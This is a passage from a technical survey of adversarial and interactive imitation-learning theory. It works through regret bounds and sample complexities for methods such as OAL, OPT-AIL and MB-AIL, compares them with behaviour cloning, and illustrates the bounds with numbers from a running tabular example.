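$$\sum_k\langle r,d^{\pi^E}-d^{(k)}\rangle=\sum_k\langle w^{(k)},d^{\pi^E}-d^{(k)}\rangle+\sum_k\langle r-w^{(k)},d^{\pi^E}-d^{(k)}\rangle .$$

The first sum on the right is the policy player's regret against the expert, and the second is the adversary's regret against the true reward. The policy player therefore only has to do about as well as the expert on the rewards the adversary chooses, rather than find the best policy for each one. The adversary has only the demonstrations, not $d^{\pi^E}$ itself, which adds at most $K$ times the estimation error.

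Projected gradient steps keep the adversary's regret small by the proof given earlier. The policy player's regret is harder to control.

### Why optimism works when the rewards keep changing

The adversary changes the reward after every episode, partly in response to what the learner did. A policy player that always switched to the best policy for the latest reward could do very badly. Suppose there are two actions, and the reward alternates between favouring one and the other. The player always chooses the action that the previous reward favoured, so it earns nothing. Either fixed action would earn 1 in every second episode, so the player's regret grows in proportion to $K$.

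OAL's policy player avoids this by changing its policy in small steps. It also has an advantage over most learners with changing rewards because it is given the adversary's whole reward table, so only the dynamics are unknown.

To bound the regret against any fixed policy $\pi$, Shani and colleagues rely on earlier analyses of this update. The argument compares both policies with the learner's own estimate $\hat V^{(k)}$ of the value of $\pi^{(k)}$:

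$$V(\pi)-V(\pi^{(k)})=\big(V(\pi)-\hat V^{(k)}\big)+\big(\hat V^{(k)}-V(\pi^{(k)})\big),$$

with all values taken under $w^{(k)}$. With high probability, the bonus is at least as large as the error that $\hat P$ causes.

- Because of the bonus, model error can't make $V(\pi)$ exceed $\hat V^{(k)}$. It can do so only because $\pi$ chooses actions with higher estimated values than $\pi^{(k)}$ does. In each state, these differences add up to the regret of multiplicative weights, at most $H\sqrt{2K\ln A}$. The states are weighted by the visits of $\pi$, which stay the same from round to round, so the total over $H$ steps is at most $H^2\sqrt{2K\ln A}$.
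- The estimate $\hat V^{(k)}$ can exceed the true value of $\pi^{(k)}$ by at most twice the bonuses that the policy expects to collect in an episode. A large overestimate means that the policy is heading for pairs with few visits, and running it reduces their bonuses. Over $K$ episodes, the bonuses add up to order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$.

For the task with 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, the changing rewards contribute about $167\sqrt K$, while the unknown dynamics contribute about $4{,}000\sqrt K$ before constants and logarithms. The unknown dynamics also contribute the larger term for the adversary. Its gradient steps contribute only order $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$, but it computes the policy's visits in the learned model, and the errors in that model add a term of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$.

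### What more episodes can't fix

Together these bounds give the main theorem. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\lesssim\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+\sqrt{\frac{H^3SAK^2}{N}} .$$

Dividing by $K$ gives the average gap per episode, $\sqrt{H^4S^2A/K}+\sqrt{H^3SA/N}$. The first term, which comes from exploration, goes to zero as $K$ grows. In the example it falls to 1 after about 16 million episodes, ten times the corresponding figure for MB-TAIL.

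The demonstration term, $\sqrt{H^3SA/N}$, doesn't depend on $K$, so its contribution to the total regret grows linearly with $K$. With 1,000 demonstrations, the term is about 8.9 out of a possible 10, however long training lasts. More interaction improves the match to the demonstrations, but OAL estimates the expert's visits by counting them in the demonstrations and has no way to separate out features that are due to chance. MB-TAIL uses interaction to improve that estimate.

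This term is large partly because the proof treats the whole episode as one quantity of size up to $H$. Bounding the counting error one step at a time gives $H\sqrt{SA/N}$, or about 2.8 in the example. If the expert is deterministic, Xu and colleagues reduce the bound to $H\sqrt{S/N}$, or about 1.4.

### From regret to one policy

The regret bound covers all $K$ policies together, but a user usually wants one. Xu and colleagues draw one of them at random and keep it. Let $\delta'$ be the probability that the regret bound fails, in which case the policy can lose up to $H$. For a deterministic expert, Markov's inequality then gives

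$$\Pr(\text{gap}\ge\varepsilon)\ \le\ \frac{\text{expected average gap}}{\varepsilon}\ \lesssim\ \frac1\varepsilon\left(\sqrt{\frac{H^4S^2A}{K}}+\sqrt{\frac{H^2S}{N}}+\delta' H\right).$$

To push this below $\delta$, each of the three terms in the bracket has to be below $\varepsilon\delta/3$. This takes

$$K\gtrsim\frac{H^4S^2A}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2},\qquad N\gtrsim\frac{H^2S}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

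Xu and colleagues give the number of demonstrations without the factor of $\delta^2$, but their inequality requires it. A failure probability of 5% multiplies the numbers of episodes and demonstrations by 400. In the example, reaching a gap of 1 then takes on the order of 6.4 billion episodes and 800,000 demonstrations.

As before, the bound also assumes that no policy beats the expert. Otherwise, policies that beat the expert can offset worse ones in the average. In the one-state game with a 70–30 expert, suppose only action 1 earns a reward, and 70% of the learner's policies always take action 1 while the rest always take action 2. The average gap is zero, but a policy drawn at random has a 30% chance of having a gap of 0.7.

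Drawing a new policy before every episode avoids both problems. The failure probability then appears only inside a logarithm. But this approach requires storing all the policies, which in the example means 16 million policies of 800 numbers each.

### Does an imitator need to explore?

The exploration bonus might seem wasteful, since the expert's demonstrations already show where to go. Abbeel and Ng argued in 2005 that a learner with such demonstrations doesn't need to explore if it observes the true reward. Their guarantee requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ demonstrations, enough to estimate the dynamics wherever the expert goes.

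Shani and colleagues tested OAL with and without the bonus on a chain of 32 steps that has a good state and a dead end. The expert always chooses the action meant to keep it in the good state, though this action sometimes fails. The other action always leads to the dead end. Over 10,000 episodes, OAL had lower regret with the bonus, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

They also tried building the first model from the demonstrations. When the expert's action rarely failed, this helped almost as much as exploring. When it often failed, few demonstrations were still in the good state at late steps, and using them helped little. The chain is a standard hard case for exploration, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other tasks.

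### Experiments with neural networks

The deep version of OAL keeps the small steps but leaves out the bonus. Shani and colleagues compared it with GAIL on simulated robots, using 10 demonstrations and five runs per setting. The adversary chose either a linear function of the state features or a neural network. They trained the policy with either TRPO or mirror descent policy optimisation (MDPO), which approximates OAL's policy step and reuses old data.

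"Online Apprenticeship Learning" says in its discussion of the results that both versions of OAL outperform GAIL, but its introduction more cautiously calls OAL comparable to GAIL. The comparison slightly favours the neural version, because the experiments penalised steep gradients in its reward network but not in GAIL's discriminator. In a separate test on the HalfCheetah robot, this penalty made both methods more stable.

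The linear rewards did almost as well as the neural ones. This is surprising because feature-based methods did worse than random on the Ant robot in Ho and Ermon's experiments. Even if a linear reward can't express the true one, it can still lead the policy to good behaviour.

All three methods, including GAIL, did much better with MDPO as the policy optimiser than with TRPO. MDPO differs from TRPO in both its update and its reuse of data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of small steps from the effect of reusing data.

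### Features instead of a table of states

OAL's bound grows with the number of states, which rules out most practical problems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, replace the table with $d$ known features. They assume that the transition probabilities are linear in features of the state, action and next state,

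$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a,s'),\theta_h\rangle,$$

with an unknown vector $\theta_h$, and that rewards are linear in features of the state and action. The learner estimates $\theta_h$ by regression and adds a bonus for unfamiliar feature directions. Their algorithm, OGAP, otherwise follows OAL, except that the adversary uses the features of the single episode just played as a noisy estimate of the policy's visits. Its regret is of order

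$$H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt K+\frac{KH^{3/2}d}{\sqrt N},$$

with no dependence on the number of states. This helps only if a short list of features describes the dynamics. An ordinary table fits the assumption with $d=S^2A$, which is 1,600 in the example. At that size, pushing the exploration part of the average gap below 1 takes about 41 trillion episodes, against 16 million for OAL. Part of the difference arises because OGAP allows rewards as large as $\sqrt d$.

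Liu and colleagues also cover a learner that can't interact but has extra recordings of non-expert behaviour. Their offline algorithm, PGAP, *subtracts* the uncertainty term instead of adding it, because a learner that can't explore should avoid unfamiliar actions. If the $N_2$ extra recordings cover the expert's behaviour well, the gap has terms of order $H^2d^{3/2}/\sqrt{N_2}$ and $H^{3/2}d/\sqrt N$, plus an optimisation error that shrinks with more computation.

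Many practical methods work with tasks that have no fixed end and discount later rewards, so $H$ again stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$. An earlier method for such tasks, PPIL, assumed that every policy it produced would visit every direction of the feature space. This assumption is severe because any deterministic policy violates it when each state-action pair has its own feature.

Viano and colleagues removed the assumption with ILARL. It keeps each policy fixed for a batch of about $\sqrt K$ samples and evaluates it using only that batch's data. Reusing older data would require a guarantee for all the value functions that its policies could produce, and a standard count of these functions grows with the number of states and actions. Batches avoid this problem but make learning slower. With $\sqrt K$ samples per batch, the value estimates have an error of order $K^{-1/4}$. The policy also changes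 only $\sqrt K$ times, so its average regret shrinks at the same rate, and reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples.

For episodes of fixed length, they found a faster method called BRIG. The adversary chooses a reward first, and the policy player then plans greedily for it in an optimistic model. Because the player responds to the current reward rather than the previous round's, it doesn't need small steps. This doesn't work without a fixed end, because there is no last step to plan backwards from. The learner must start from the previous round's value estimates, and a greedy policy can change too abruptly for these to remain useful.

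*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) extended the faster rate to discounted tasks. In addition to the usual bonus, the learner's model includes a chance that unfamiliar actions lead to a "heaven" state with the maximum reward forever. This keeps the value estimates bounded without cutting them off at a fixed limit. A vector of $d$ numbers and a $d\times d$ matrix then describe each policy, a description simple enough for the learner to reuse all its data. The adversary still uses online gradient descent.

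| Method | Setting | Interaction | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAL | Table of states | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| OGAP | Linear features, fixed length | $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| BRIG | Linear features, fixed length | $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| PPIL | Linear features, discounted, every policy explores | $H^9d^2/(\beta^6\varepsilon^5)$ | $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ |
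| ILARL | Linear features, discounted | $H^8d^3/\varepsilon^4$ | $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Moulin and colleagues | Linear features, discounted | $H^{9/2}d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2W^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. $\beta$ measures how well PPIL's policies explore and is at most $1/d$. $W$ bounds the length of the true reward's weight vector. At a target gap of 0.1, going from $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$ reduces the amount of interaction by a factor of 100.

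Moulin and colleagues' learner also doesn't need to see the expert's actions. It needs only the features that determine the reward, such as a car's positions in a video. Cloning is impossible with such data. Moulin and colleagues prove that some tasks require on the order of $dH^2/\varepsilon^2$ interactions even with unlimited expert data of this kind, because the learner has to find out which actions produce the features it sees.

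### Reusing episodes from recent policies

The adversary's gradient depends on which states the *current* policy visits, and with a neural network the learner estimates this by running the policy. Practical methods need fewer episodes because they also use data from older policies. In *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) asked how much old data the adversary can use before the proof fails.

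Small policy steps make reuse possible. In any state, the action probabilities of consecutive policies differ by at most order $A/\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithms, so recent policies visit nearly the same states. If the adversary averages over the $M$ most recent policies and the learner runs $B$ new episodes per round, the regret with unlimited expert data is at most of order

$$\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+\sqrt{H^2SAK}+(M-1)H^2A\sqrt K+\sqrt{\frac{H^3SAK}{BM}} .$$

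A larger $M$ reduces the sampling noise in the last term but increases the error from outdated policies in the third. The regret still grows more slowly than $K$ as long as $M$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. The best fixed $M$ is of order $(S/(HAB))^{1/3}$.

Chen and colleagues take this as support for reuse in problems with many states, but the support is limited because the first term, which comes from the policy player, is always larger than the sampling noise that reuse removes. In the running example with $B=1$, the four terms are about 4,000, 89, $400(M-1)$ and $283/\sqrt M$, each times $\sqrt K$, so the bound is smallest at $M=1$, with no reuse.

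In their experiments, reuse helped much more than this suggests. They trained agents to cross empty square rooms of up to 9 by 9 cells. With $M=32$, the agent matched the expert after about 1,000 interactions. Without reuse, it took 10,000 interactions in the smallest room and still had not matched the expert after that many in the larger ones. The formula for the best $M$ gives a value below 1 for all three rooms. Although the formula leaves out constants, the worst-case bounds evidently overstate the harm from old data here. On three simulated robots, every tested amount of reuse also worked better than no reuse.

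### Starting from states the expert visited

In all these methods, the policy player has to explore to find the states the expert visits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can take on the order of $A^H$ interactions when the learner solves a full reinforcement learning problem in each round. With $A = 4$ actions and $H = 10$ steps, that is about a million. OAL's polynomial bound is consistent with this result because it grows with the number of states, which can itself be exponential in $H$.

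The demonstrations contain the missing information. If a simulator can start an episode in any state, the learner can begin in states from the recordings and practise only what to do next. Swamy and colleagues give two algorithms:

- MMDP learns a separate policy for each step, starting with the last. At step $h$, the learner starts in a state that the expert visited at that step, tries a random action, and then follows the policies it has already learned for the later steps. It uses these episodes to solve a small matching game for step $h$ alone.
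- NRMM learns one policy for all steps. It picks a random step and an expert state from that step, tries a random action, and follows its current policy to the end. A no-regret update then improves the policy on all the data so far.

Each round of either algorithm takes at most order $H^3A^2/\varepsilon^2$ interactions, times the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and rewards, and the bound no longer has the exponential term.

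Training in the expert's states can lead to compounding errors, because after a mistake the learner may be in a state where it has never trained. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average training error, the imitation gap is at most $\bar\varepsilon H^2$, and Swamy and colleagues construct tasks where the gap is of this order. A learner that starts every episode from the beginning has a gap of at most $\bar\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}H$, where $\bar\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is its own training error per step. If both errors are 0.001 and an episode has 100 steps, the bounds are 10 and 0.1.

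Cloning has the same quadratic worst case, but resets can still do better because they expose the learner to the consequences of its later mistakes. For example, on a track with three rows, the agent has to stay out of the bottom row, and the expert always drives straight along the middle. If the learner's policy for step two wrongly steers down 10% of the time and later policies go straight, cloning the expert's first action loses about 10 rewards on average over 100 steps. MMDP instead learns to move up at step one, so the later mistake only takes it back to the middle and it loses nothing.

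Resets also work when the adversary takes small steps and the policy player responds to each new reward, though Swamy and colleagues concluded the opposite in an earlier draft. By the decomposition above, the learner only has to do as well as the expert on each reward. It does not have to find the best policy for that reward, which it may never do if it practises only in the expert's states.

A mixture called FILTER is meant to limit compounding errors by starting some episodes in expert states and others from the beginning. Its gap is at most the smaller of $\bar\varepsilon H^2$ and $\bar\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}H$. However, the paper does not prove that training on the mixture makes either error small.

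The experiments compared FILTER with cloning and with a strengthened version of GAIL on simulated robots and mazes, using 25 demonstrations for the robots and ten runs per setting. FILTER found good policies faster on four of the five tasks. Mixing the two kinds of start equally worked best for walking robots, while starting only from expert states worked best in the mazes, where the way to the goal is hard to find. Most simulators can be reset to expert states, but a physical robot usually can't jump to the middle of a recorded episode.

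## OPT-AIL and MB-AIL: guarantees for general function classes

The guarantees for interactive learning so far rely on a table of states or a list of known features, and a neural network provides neither. But a network does define a class of functions, with one function for each setting of its weights, and statistical learning theory can measure the size of such a class. *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to prove the first guarantees for an adversarial method, OPT-AIL, that takes its rewards and value functions from general classes.

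The size of a function class is measured by its covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within a small distance of one of them. The logarithm of this number behaves like a count of free parameters. For a table of rewards at one step, it is about $SA$ times another logarithmic factor. Let $L_R$ and $L_Q$ denote the largest log covering numbers at any step for the reward and value function classes, respectively.

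### Reward error and policy error

As in online apprenticeship learning, the average gap (the expert's average lead over the learner under the true reward) is the sum of two errors. The policy error is the expert's average lead under the adversary's rewards, and the reward error is the remainder.

In each episode, OPT-AIL runs its latest policy once and stores the trajectory. The adversary then updates its reward with a no-regret method, using that one trajectory to estimate the policy's state-action visits. If the losses and the reward class are convex, this method can be online gradient descent, whose average regret is of order $1/\sqrt K$. Having only finitely many demonstrations adds an error of order $H\sqrt{L_R/N}$.

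For neural rewards, the losses aren't convex in the weights. Xu and colleagues point to follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the sum of all past losses and picks the reward that minimises the result. Its average regret is also of order $1/\sqrt K$, even without convexity. It would avoid the failure in the two-weight example, where gradient steps never left the starting point. But it must find a near-global minimum in every round, and no known algorithm guarantees that for deep networks. The theorem adds any shortfall to the gap as a separate term.

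### Optimism without counting visits

Earlier methods explore by adding a bonus to pairs that the learner has rarely visited, but a network that never sees the same state twice has nothing to count. OPT-AIL instead fits a value function $Q$ to the stored episodes by minimising

$$B_k(Q)-\lambda\max_a Q_1(s_1,a).$$

The term $B_k(Q)$ sums the squared differences between $Q$ at one step and the current reward plus the best value of $Q$ at the next step, then subtracts the part of this error that comes only from random next states. The second term favours value functions that predict a high total reward from the starting state $s_1$. The learner then takes the action with the highest value in every state. If the prediction is too high, the resulting episodes provide the data to correct it.

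The first half of the proof bounds how far the chosen $Q$ can underestimate the optimal value for the current reward. The optimal value function is one of the candidates, so the chosen $Q$ can predict a lower value only if it fits the data better. Let $E_k$ be the squared error that the chosen $Q$ would make, on average, along all earlier policies, and let $L=L_Q+L_R$. Up to constants and logarithms, the underestimate is at most $(H^4L-E_k/2)/\lambda$.

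The other half bounds how far the promise can exceed the policy's actual value. This depends on the environment, and the generalised eluder coefficient measures it. Leaving out smaller terms, this coefficient is the smallest $d$ for which, whatever $\mu>0$ we pick,

$$\sum_k\big(\text{promise}_k-V^{w^{(k)}}(\pi^{(k)})\big)\le\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_k E_k+\frac{d}{2\mu}.$$

If $d$ is small, a value function that is accurate for all the earlier policies can't keep being wrong about the next one. In the tabular case, each such error must involve a state-action pair that earlier policies rarely visited, and eventually no such pairs remain. Setting $\mu=1/\lambda$ cancels the terms in $E_k$ and leaves an average policy error of about $H^4L/\lambda+\lambda d/(2K)$. The best $\lambda$ reduces this to order $\sqrt{H^4dL/K}$.

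Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes, up to constants and logarithms,

$$N\gtrsim\frac{H^2L_R}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad K\gtrsim\frac{H^4d\,(L_Q+L_R)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If a tabular problem is treated as linear, with one feature per state-action pair, these bounds become $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^5S^2A^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In the task with 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, reaching a gap of 1 takes on the order of 8,000 demonstrations and 640 million episodes, compared with 630 and 1.6 million for MB-TAIL, which works only on tabular problems.

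The value class must also contain the optimal value function for every reward the adversary might choose, and it must be complete, meaning that one step of backward planning from any member gives another member. A bigger network doesn't necessarily help with completeness, because the condition applies to the new members too. Xu and colleagues list the completeness requirement as a limitation.

### The neural version of OPT-AIL

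In practice, OPT-AIL updates its reward by follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), which picks the reward that minimises the total loss over all earlier rounds plus a penalty that limits how much the reward changes between rounds. With linear losses and the penalty $\|w\|^2/(2\eta)$, FTRL is close to online gradient descent, differing only in that it projects the running sum of steps, while gradient descent projects after every step. The projection had no effect in the ten rounds of the one-state game, so FTRL would have produced the same rewards.

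FTRL also justifies training the reward on old episodes, because its update needs the sum of all past losses. Chen and colleagues instead treated these episodes as an outdated estimate of the states the current policy visits.

Xu and colleagues tested OPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks from the DMControl benchmark, with 1, 4, 7 or 10 demonstrations, 500,000 interactions and five runs per setting. They compared it with cloning, PPIL, FILTER, IQLearn (which learns a value function that represents both reward and policy) and HyPE (which mixes expert data into the policy's training). OPT-AIL matched or beat all of them on every task. With a single demonstration, it was the only method to reach or approach the expert's level on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop.

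The neural version penalises steep gradients in the reward network. Xu and colleagues used a weaker penalty on three of the tasks but kept the default for the baselines, which they report worked well. The optimism term had a weight of only 0.001, and no run left it out, so the experiments can't show whether it helped.

### MB-AIL and second-order bounds

OPT-AIL's bounds allow for the worst case, in which the total reward varies over its whole range from 0 to $H$. Many environments are more predictable. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* presents an algorithm called MB-AIL and proves bounds that improve in such environments.

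MB-AIL also updates its reward by FTRL, but it learns a model of the dynamics instead of a value function. It keeps every candidate model that assigns the stored transitions almost as high a likelihood as the best candidate does. It then picks the pair of policy and remaining model with the highest value under the current reward. This search is hard in general, so practical versions train a small ensemble of models.

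A second-order bound depends on the variance of the total reward. The idea is familiar from averages. If we estimate an expected total between 0 and $H$ from $N$ episodes, the error is about $\sqrt{\sigma^2/N}+H/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. A worst-case bound replaces $\sigma$ with $H$, which hides the faster second term. For MB-AIL, the average gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_E^2L_R}{N}}+\frac{HL_R}{N}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2d_EL_P}{K}}+\frac{Hd_EL_P}{K}+\frac{H}{\sqrt K},$$

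if the model class is at least as large as the reward class. Here $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's total reward, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance for any policy, and $L_P$ is the log-size of the model class. The eluder dimension $d_E$ limits how often models that agree on the data so far can disagree about a new pair.

The number of demonstrations grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$ once $\sigma_E^2$ is below about $H\varepsilon$. With $H=10$ and a target gap of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the standard deviation of the expert's total reward must be below about 1. Imitating an expert with a standard deviation of 3 takes about $1{,}000\,L_R$ demonstrations, compared with $100\,L_R$ if the total reward never varies.

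However, the bound uses the variances under the worst reward in the class. An expert who earns the same true reward in every episode can still have a large $\sigma_E^2$ if its total reward varies between episodes under another reward in the class. The last term, $H/\sqrt K$, comes from FTRL and remains even when nothing is random, so the number of episodes needed for the guarantee always grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$.

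In a random environment, $\sigma_E^2$ is positive even for a deterministic expert. MB-AIL's bound then requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, while cloning requires only $1/\varepsilon$. For the same kind of expert in tabular problems, MB-TAIL also achieves $1/\varepsilon$ by running a cloned policy to estimate most of the expert's visits. The gap therefore comes from estimating visits by simply counting them in the demonstrations, although the MB-AIL paper calls it a fundamental gap between the two approaches because matching visits requires estimating them. Extending MB-TAIL's estimator to general function classes is an open problem.

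### How much data any method needs

The same paper proves lower bounds using a task in which one part of the learner's first action has to fit hidden dynamics and another part has to fit a hidden reward. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, any method needs at least order

$$N\gtrsim\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad K\gtrsim\frac{\sigma^2L_P^2\,e^{-N}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The demonstration bound matches MB-AIL except for the factor $L_R$. Based on the episode bound, the paper describes MB-AIL's use of interaction as optimal when demonstrations are few. For a fixed class of models, however, the two bounds together don't show that the number of episodes has to grow as the target gap shrinks. The demonstration bound requires $N$ to be of order $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, and with that many demonstrations $\sigma^2e^{-N}/\varepsilon^2$ stays below a constant, because $e^{-N}$ shrinks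 so quickly. It is already about 0.00005 with ten demonstrations.

### Fewer interactions on simulated robots

The experiments compared MB-AIL with cloning, GAIL and OPT-AIL on three simulated robots, with 64 demonstrations and three runs per method. The last two columns give approximately how many interactions each method needed to reach its best performance.

| Robot | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Interactions, OPT-AIL | Interactions, MB-AIL |
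|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, MB-AIL scored about the same as OPT-AIL with roughly a third as much interaction with the environment. On Humanoid, the interaction counts aren't comparable because OPT-AIL levelled off at about a third of the expert's score. GAIL's low score on Humanoid may be partly due to shorter training, since it matched its expert there in Ho and Ermon's much longer runs.

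### Starting both players from the demonstrations

Another way to reduce interaction with the environment is to start the game closer to its solution. CoPT-AIL, a 2026 method by Xu and colleagues, does this by using behavioral cloning to initialize both the policy and the reward, though its theory covers only the tabular setting. The table below omits constants and logarithmic factors, and its last column uses the running example with 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 rounds.

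| Source of error | Random start | Start from the demonstrations | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | $H/K$ | $C\,SAH^2/(KN)$ | 0.01 → 0.008 $C$ |
| Policy updates | $\sqrt{H^4\ln A/K}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^4/(KN)}$ | 3.7 → 0.9 |
| Too few demonstrations | $\sqrt{SAH^2/N}$ | the same | 2.8 → 2.8 |

Cloning reduces the error from policy updates by starting the policy closer to the expert. The error from the first reward depends on $C$, the largest ratio, over all states, of the clone's probability of being in a state to the expert's. $C$ is at least 1, and is huge if the clone often enters states that the expert almost never visits. Neither change reduces the error from having too few demonstrations.

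In these bounds, nearly all the improvement comes from the policy. But in experiments on the same eight DMControl tasks, with three runs each, starting from a cloned policy alone was about as slow as starting at random, and it was unstable on Cartpole Swingup and Finger Spin. Starting both the policy and the reward from the demonstrations was faster and more stable, most clearly on Walker Stand and Walker Walk. The ablation didn't include a pretrained reward with a random policy, so it can't separate the reward's own effect from that of the combination. This mismatch between the bounds and the experiments likely arises because the bounds count the error from a bad first reward in only one round, whereas a neural policy can lose much of what it learned from cloning in its first few updates.

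### The case for plain cloning

All of this machinery has a simple competitor. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the log loss, the standard objective that makes the recorded actions as likely as possible. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class $\Pi$ of policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone then satisfies

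$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)\le\frac{8H}{N}\ln\frac{2|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

with no interaction at all. The older argument charged up to $H$ for a mistake at each of $H$ steps. Foster and colleagues consider whole episodes instead:

1. An episode costs nothing if the clone would have agreed with the expert throughout, and at most $H$ otherwise. The gap is therefore at most $H$ times the probability of any disagreement.
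2. This probability is the same whether the expert acts and we check the clone, or the clone acts and we check the expert, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree.
3. The log loss adds up over the steps of an episode, so minimising it fits the distribution of whole episodes. This makes the probability of any disagreement of order $\ln|\Pi|/N$.

How the bound grows with $H$ depends on the policy class. In the running example, the class of policies that use one table for all ten steps has $\ln|\Pi|=20\ln4\approx28$. With $\delta=0.05$, about 2,500 demonstrations guarantee a gap of 1. With a separate table for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ is ten times larger, the same guarantee requires about 22,500 demonstrations, and the $H^2$ dependence returns. Practical policies almost always use the same network at every step.

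Foster and colleagues also construct a task with two possible policies in which no method can do better than order $H/N$. This limit holds even if the learner knows the dynamics and can ask the expert what to do, so it applies to adversarial methods too.

These results weaken the OPT-AIL paper's claim that OPT-AIL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning by a factor of $H$. The paper's figure for cloning assumes a stochastic expert and a separate policy at each step. The factor of $H$ can disappear when all steps share one network, and cloning also has a better dependence on $\varepsilon$ than OPT-AIL when the expert is deterministic.

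In experiments on Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled so that the expert's total stayed the same, the clone's loss didn't grow with episode length. The clone had the same architecture as the expert, so its policy class contained the expert's policy. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length because longer sequences required a more complex expert.

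### What the game can still gain

The adversarial game helps most when the reward is simpler than the policy. For example, a driver who takes the fastest route has a reward with few parameters, but the right turn at each junction depends on the whole road map. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows with the complexity of the policy, $\ln|\Pi|$. MB-AIL learns the map by interaction, so it needs only enough demonstrations to cover the complexity of the reward. If only one reward is possible, it needs none.

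The MB-AIL experiments give some support for this. On Walker2d, halving the width of the reward network from 256 units to 128 barely changed the score (4,170 and 4,110). Reducing the policy network from 1,024 units to 256 cut the score to 705. But this measures how large a network the method needs, which is only loosely related to how many demonstrations it needs.

When the expert randomises, cloning loses its fast rate and has error of order $\sqrt{\sigma_\pi^2\ln|\Pi|/N}$, plus a term that shrinks faster. Here $\sigma_\pi^2$ measures only the variation in reward caused by the expert's own choices. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the $\sqrt{\sigma_\pi^2/N}$ term in general. The game may replace $\ln|\Pi|$ with $L_R$, but MB-AIL's variance also includes the randomness of the environment, so its bound can be worse than cloning's even when rewards are simple.

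The case for cloning is weakest in its assumption that the policy class contains the expert. Suppose even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert at a fraction $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{apx}}$ of steps. If cloning minimises the number of disagreements, its bound then includes a term of order $H^2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{apx}}$, which more data can't reduce. With 100 steps and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{apx}}=0.001$, this term is about 10, out of a maximum total reward of 100. Foster and colleagues show that a stricter measure of the mismatch, taken over whole episodes, removes one factor of $H$.

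The proof replaces the expert with the policy that most closely matches the demonstrations, and the bound includes that policy's remaining distance from them. This policy may choose different actions from the expert and still earn as much under every reward in the reward class, but it can be hard for the policy player to find. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) asks when interactive methods can avoid compounding errors with a reasonable amount of computation if the expert is outside the policy class. It notes that practising in the expert's states is natural when the expert is in the class, because the learner is then searching for the expert's own policy. Otherwise, the best available policy may depend on states that the expert rarely visits, which weakens the case for resetting a simulator to recorded states.

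*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives the most direct reply to Foster and colleagues. Its method, OVI, needs a class that contains the expert's value function $Q^E$, but not the expert's policy. It starts from an identity for the gap:

$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)=\sum_h\sum_s d_h^\pi(s)\sum_a\big(\pi_h^E(a\mid s)-\pi_h(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_h^E(s,a).$$

Since the learner doesn't know $Q^E$, an adversary picks the value function in the class that makes the right side largest. OVI learns the policy one step at a time, starting with the first. The policy at earlier steps determines which states the learner reaches, so the distribution of those states stays fixed while the learner plays the game for the current step. The learner asks the expert what to do in those states.

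OVI's bound on the number of questions grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, but it depends on the size of the value class, not the policy class. The paper also proves that no method limited to recordings can have such a guarantee from this assumption alone. Assuming a class that contains the true reward isn't enough either, even if the method can ask questions. A reward class is enough for MB-AIL because it also assumes a class that contains the true dynamics.

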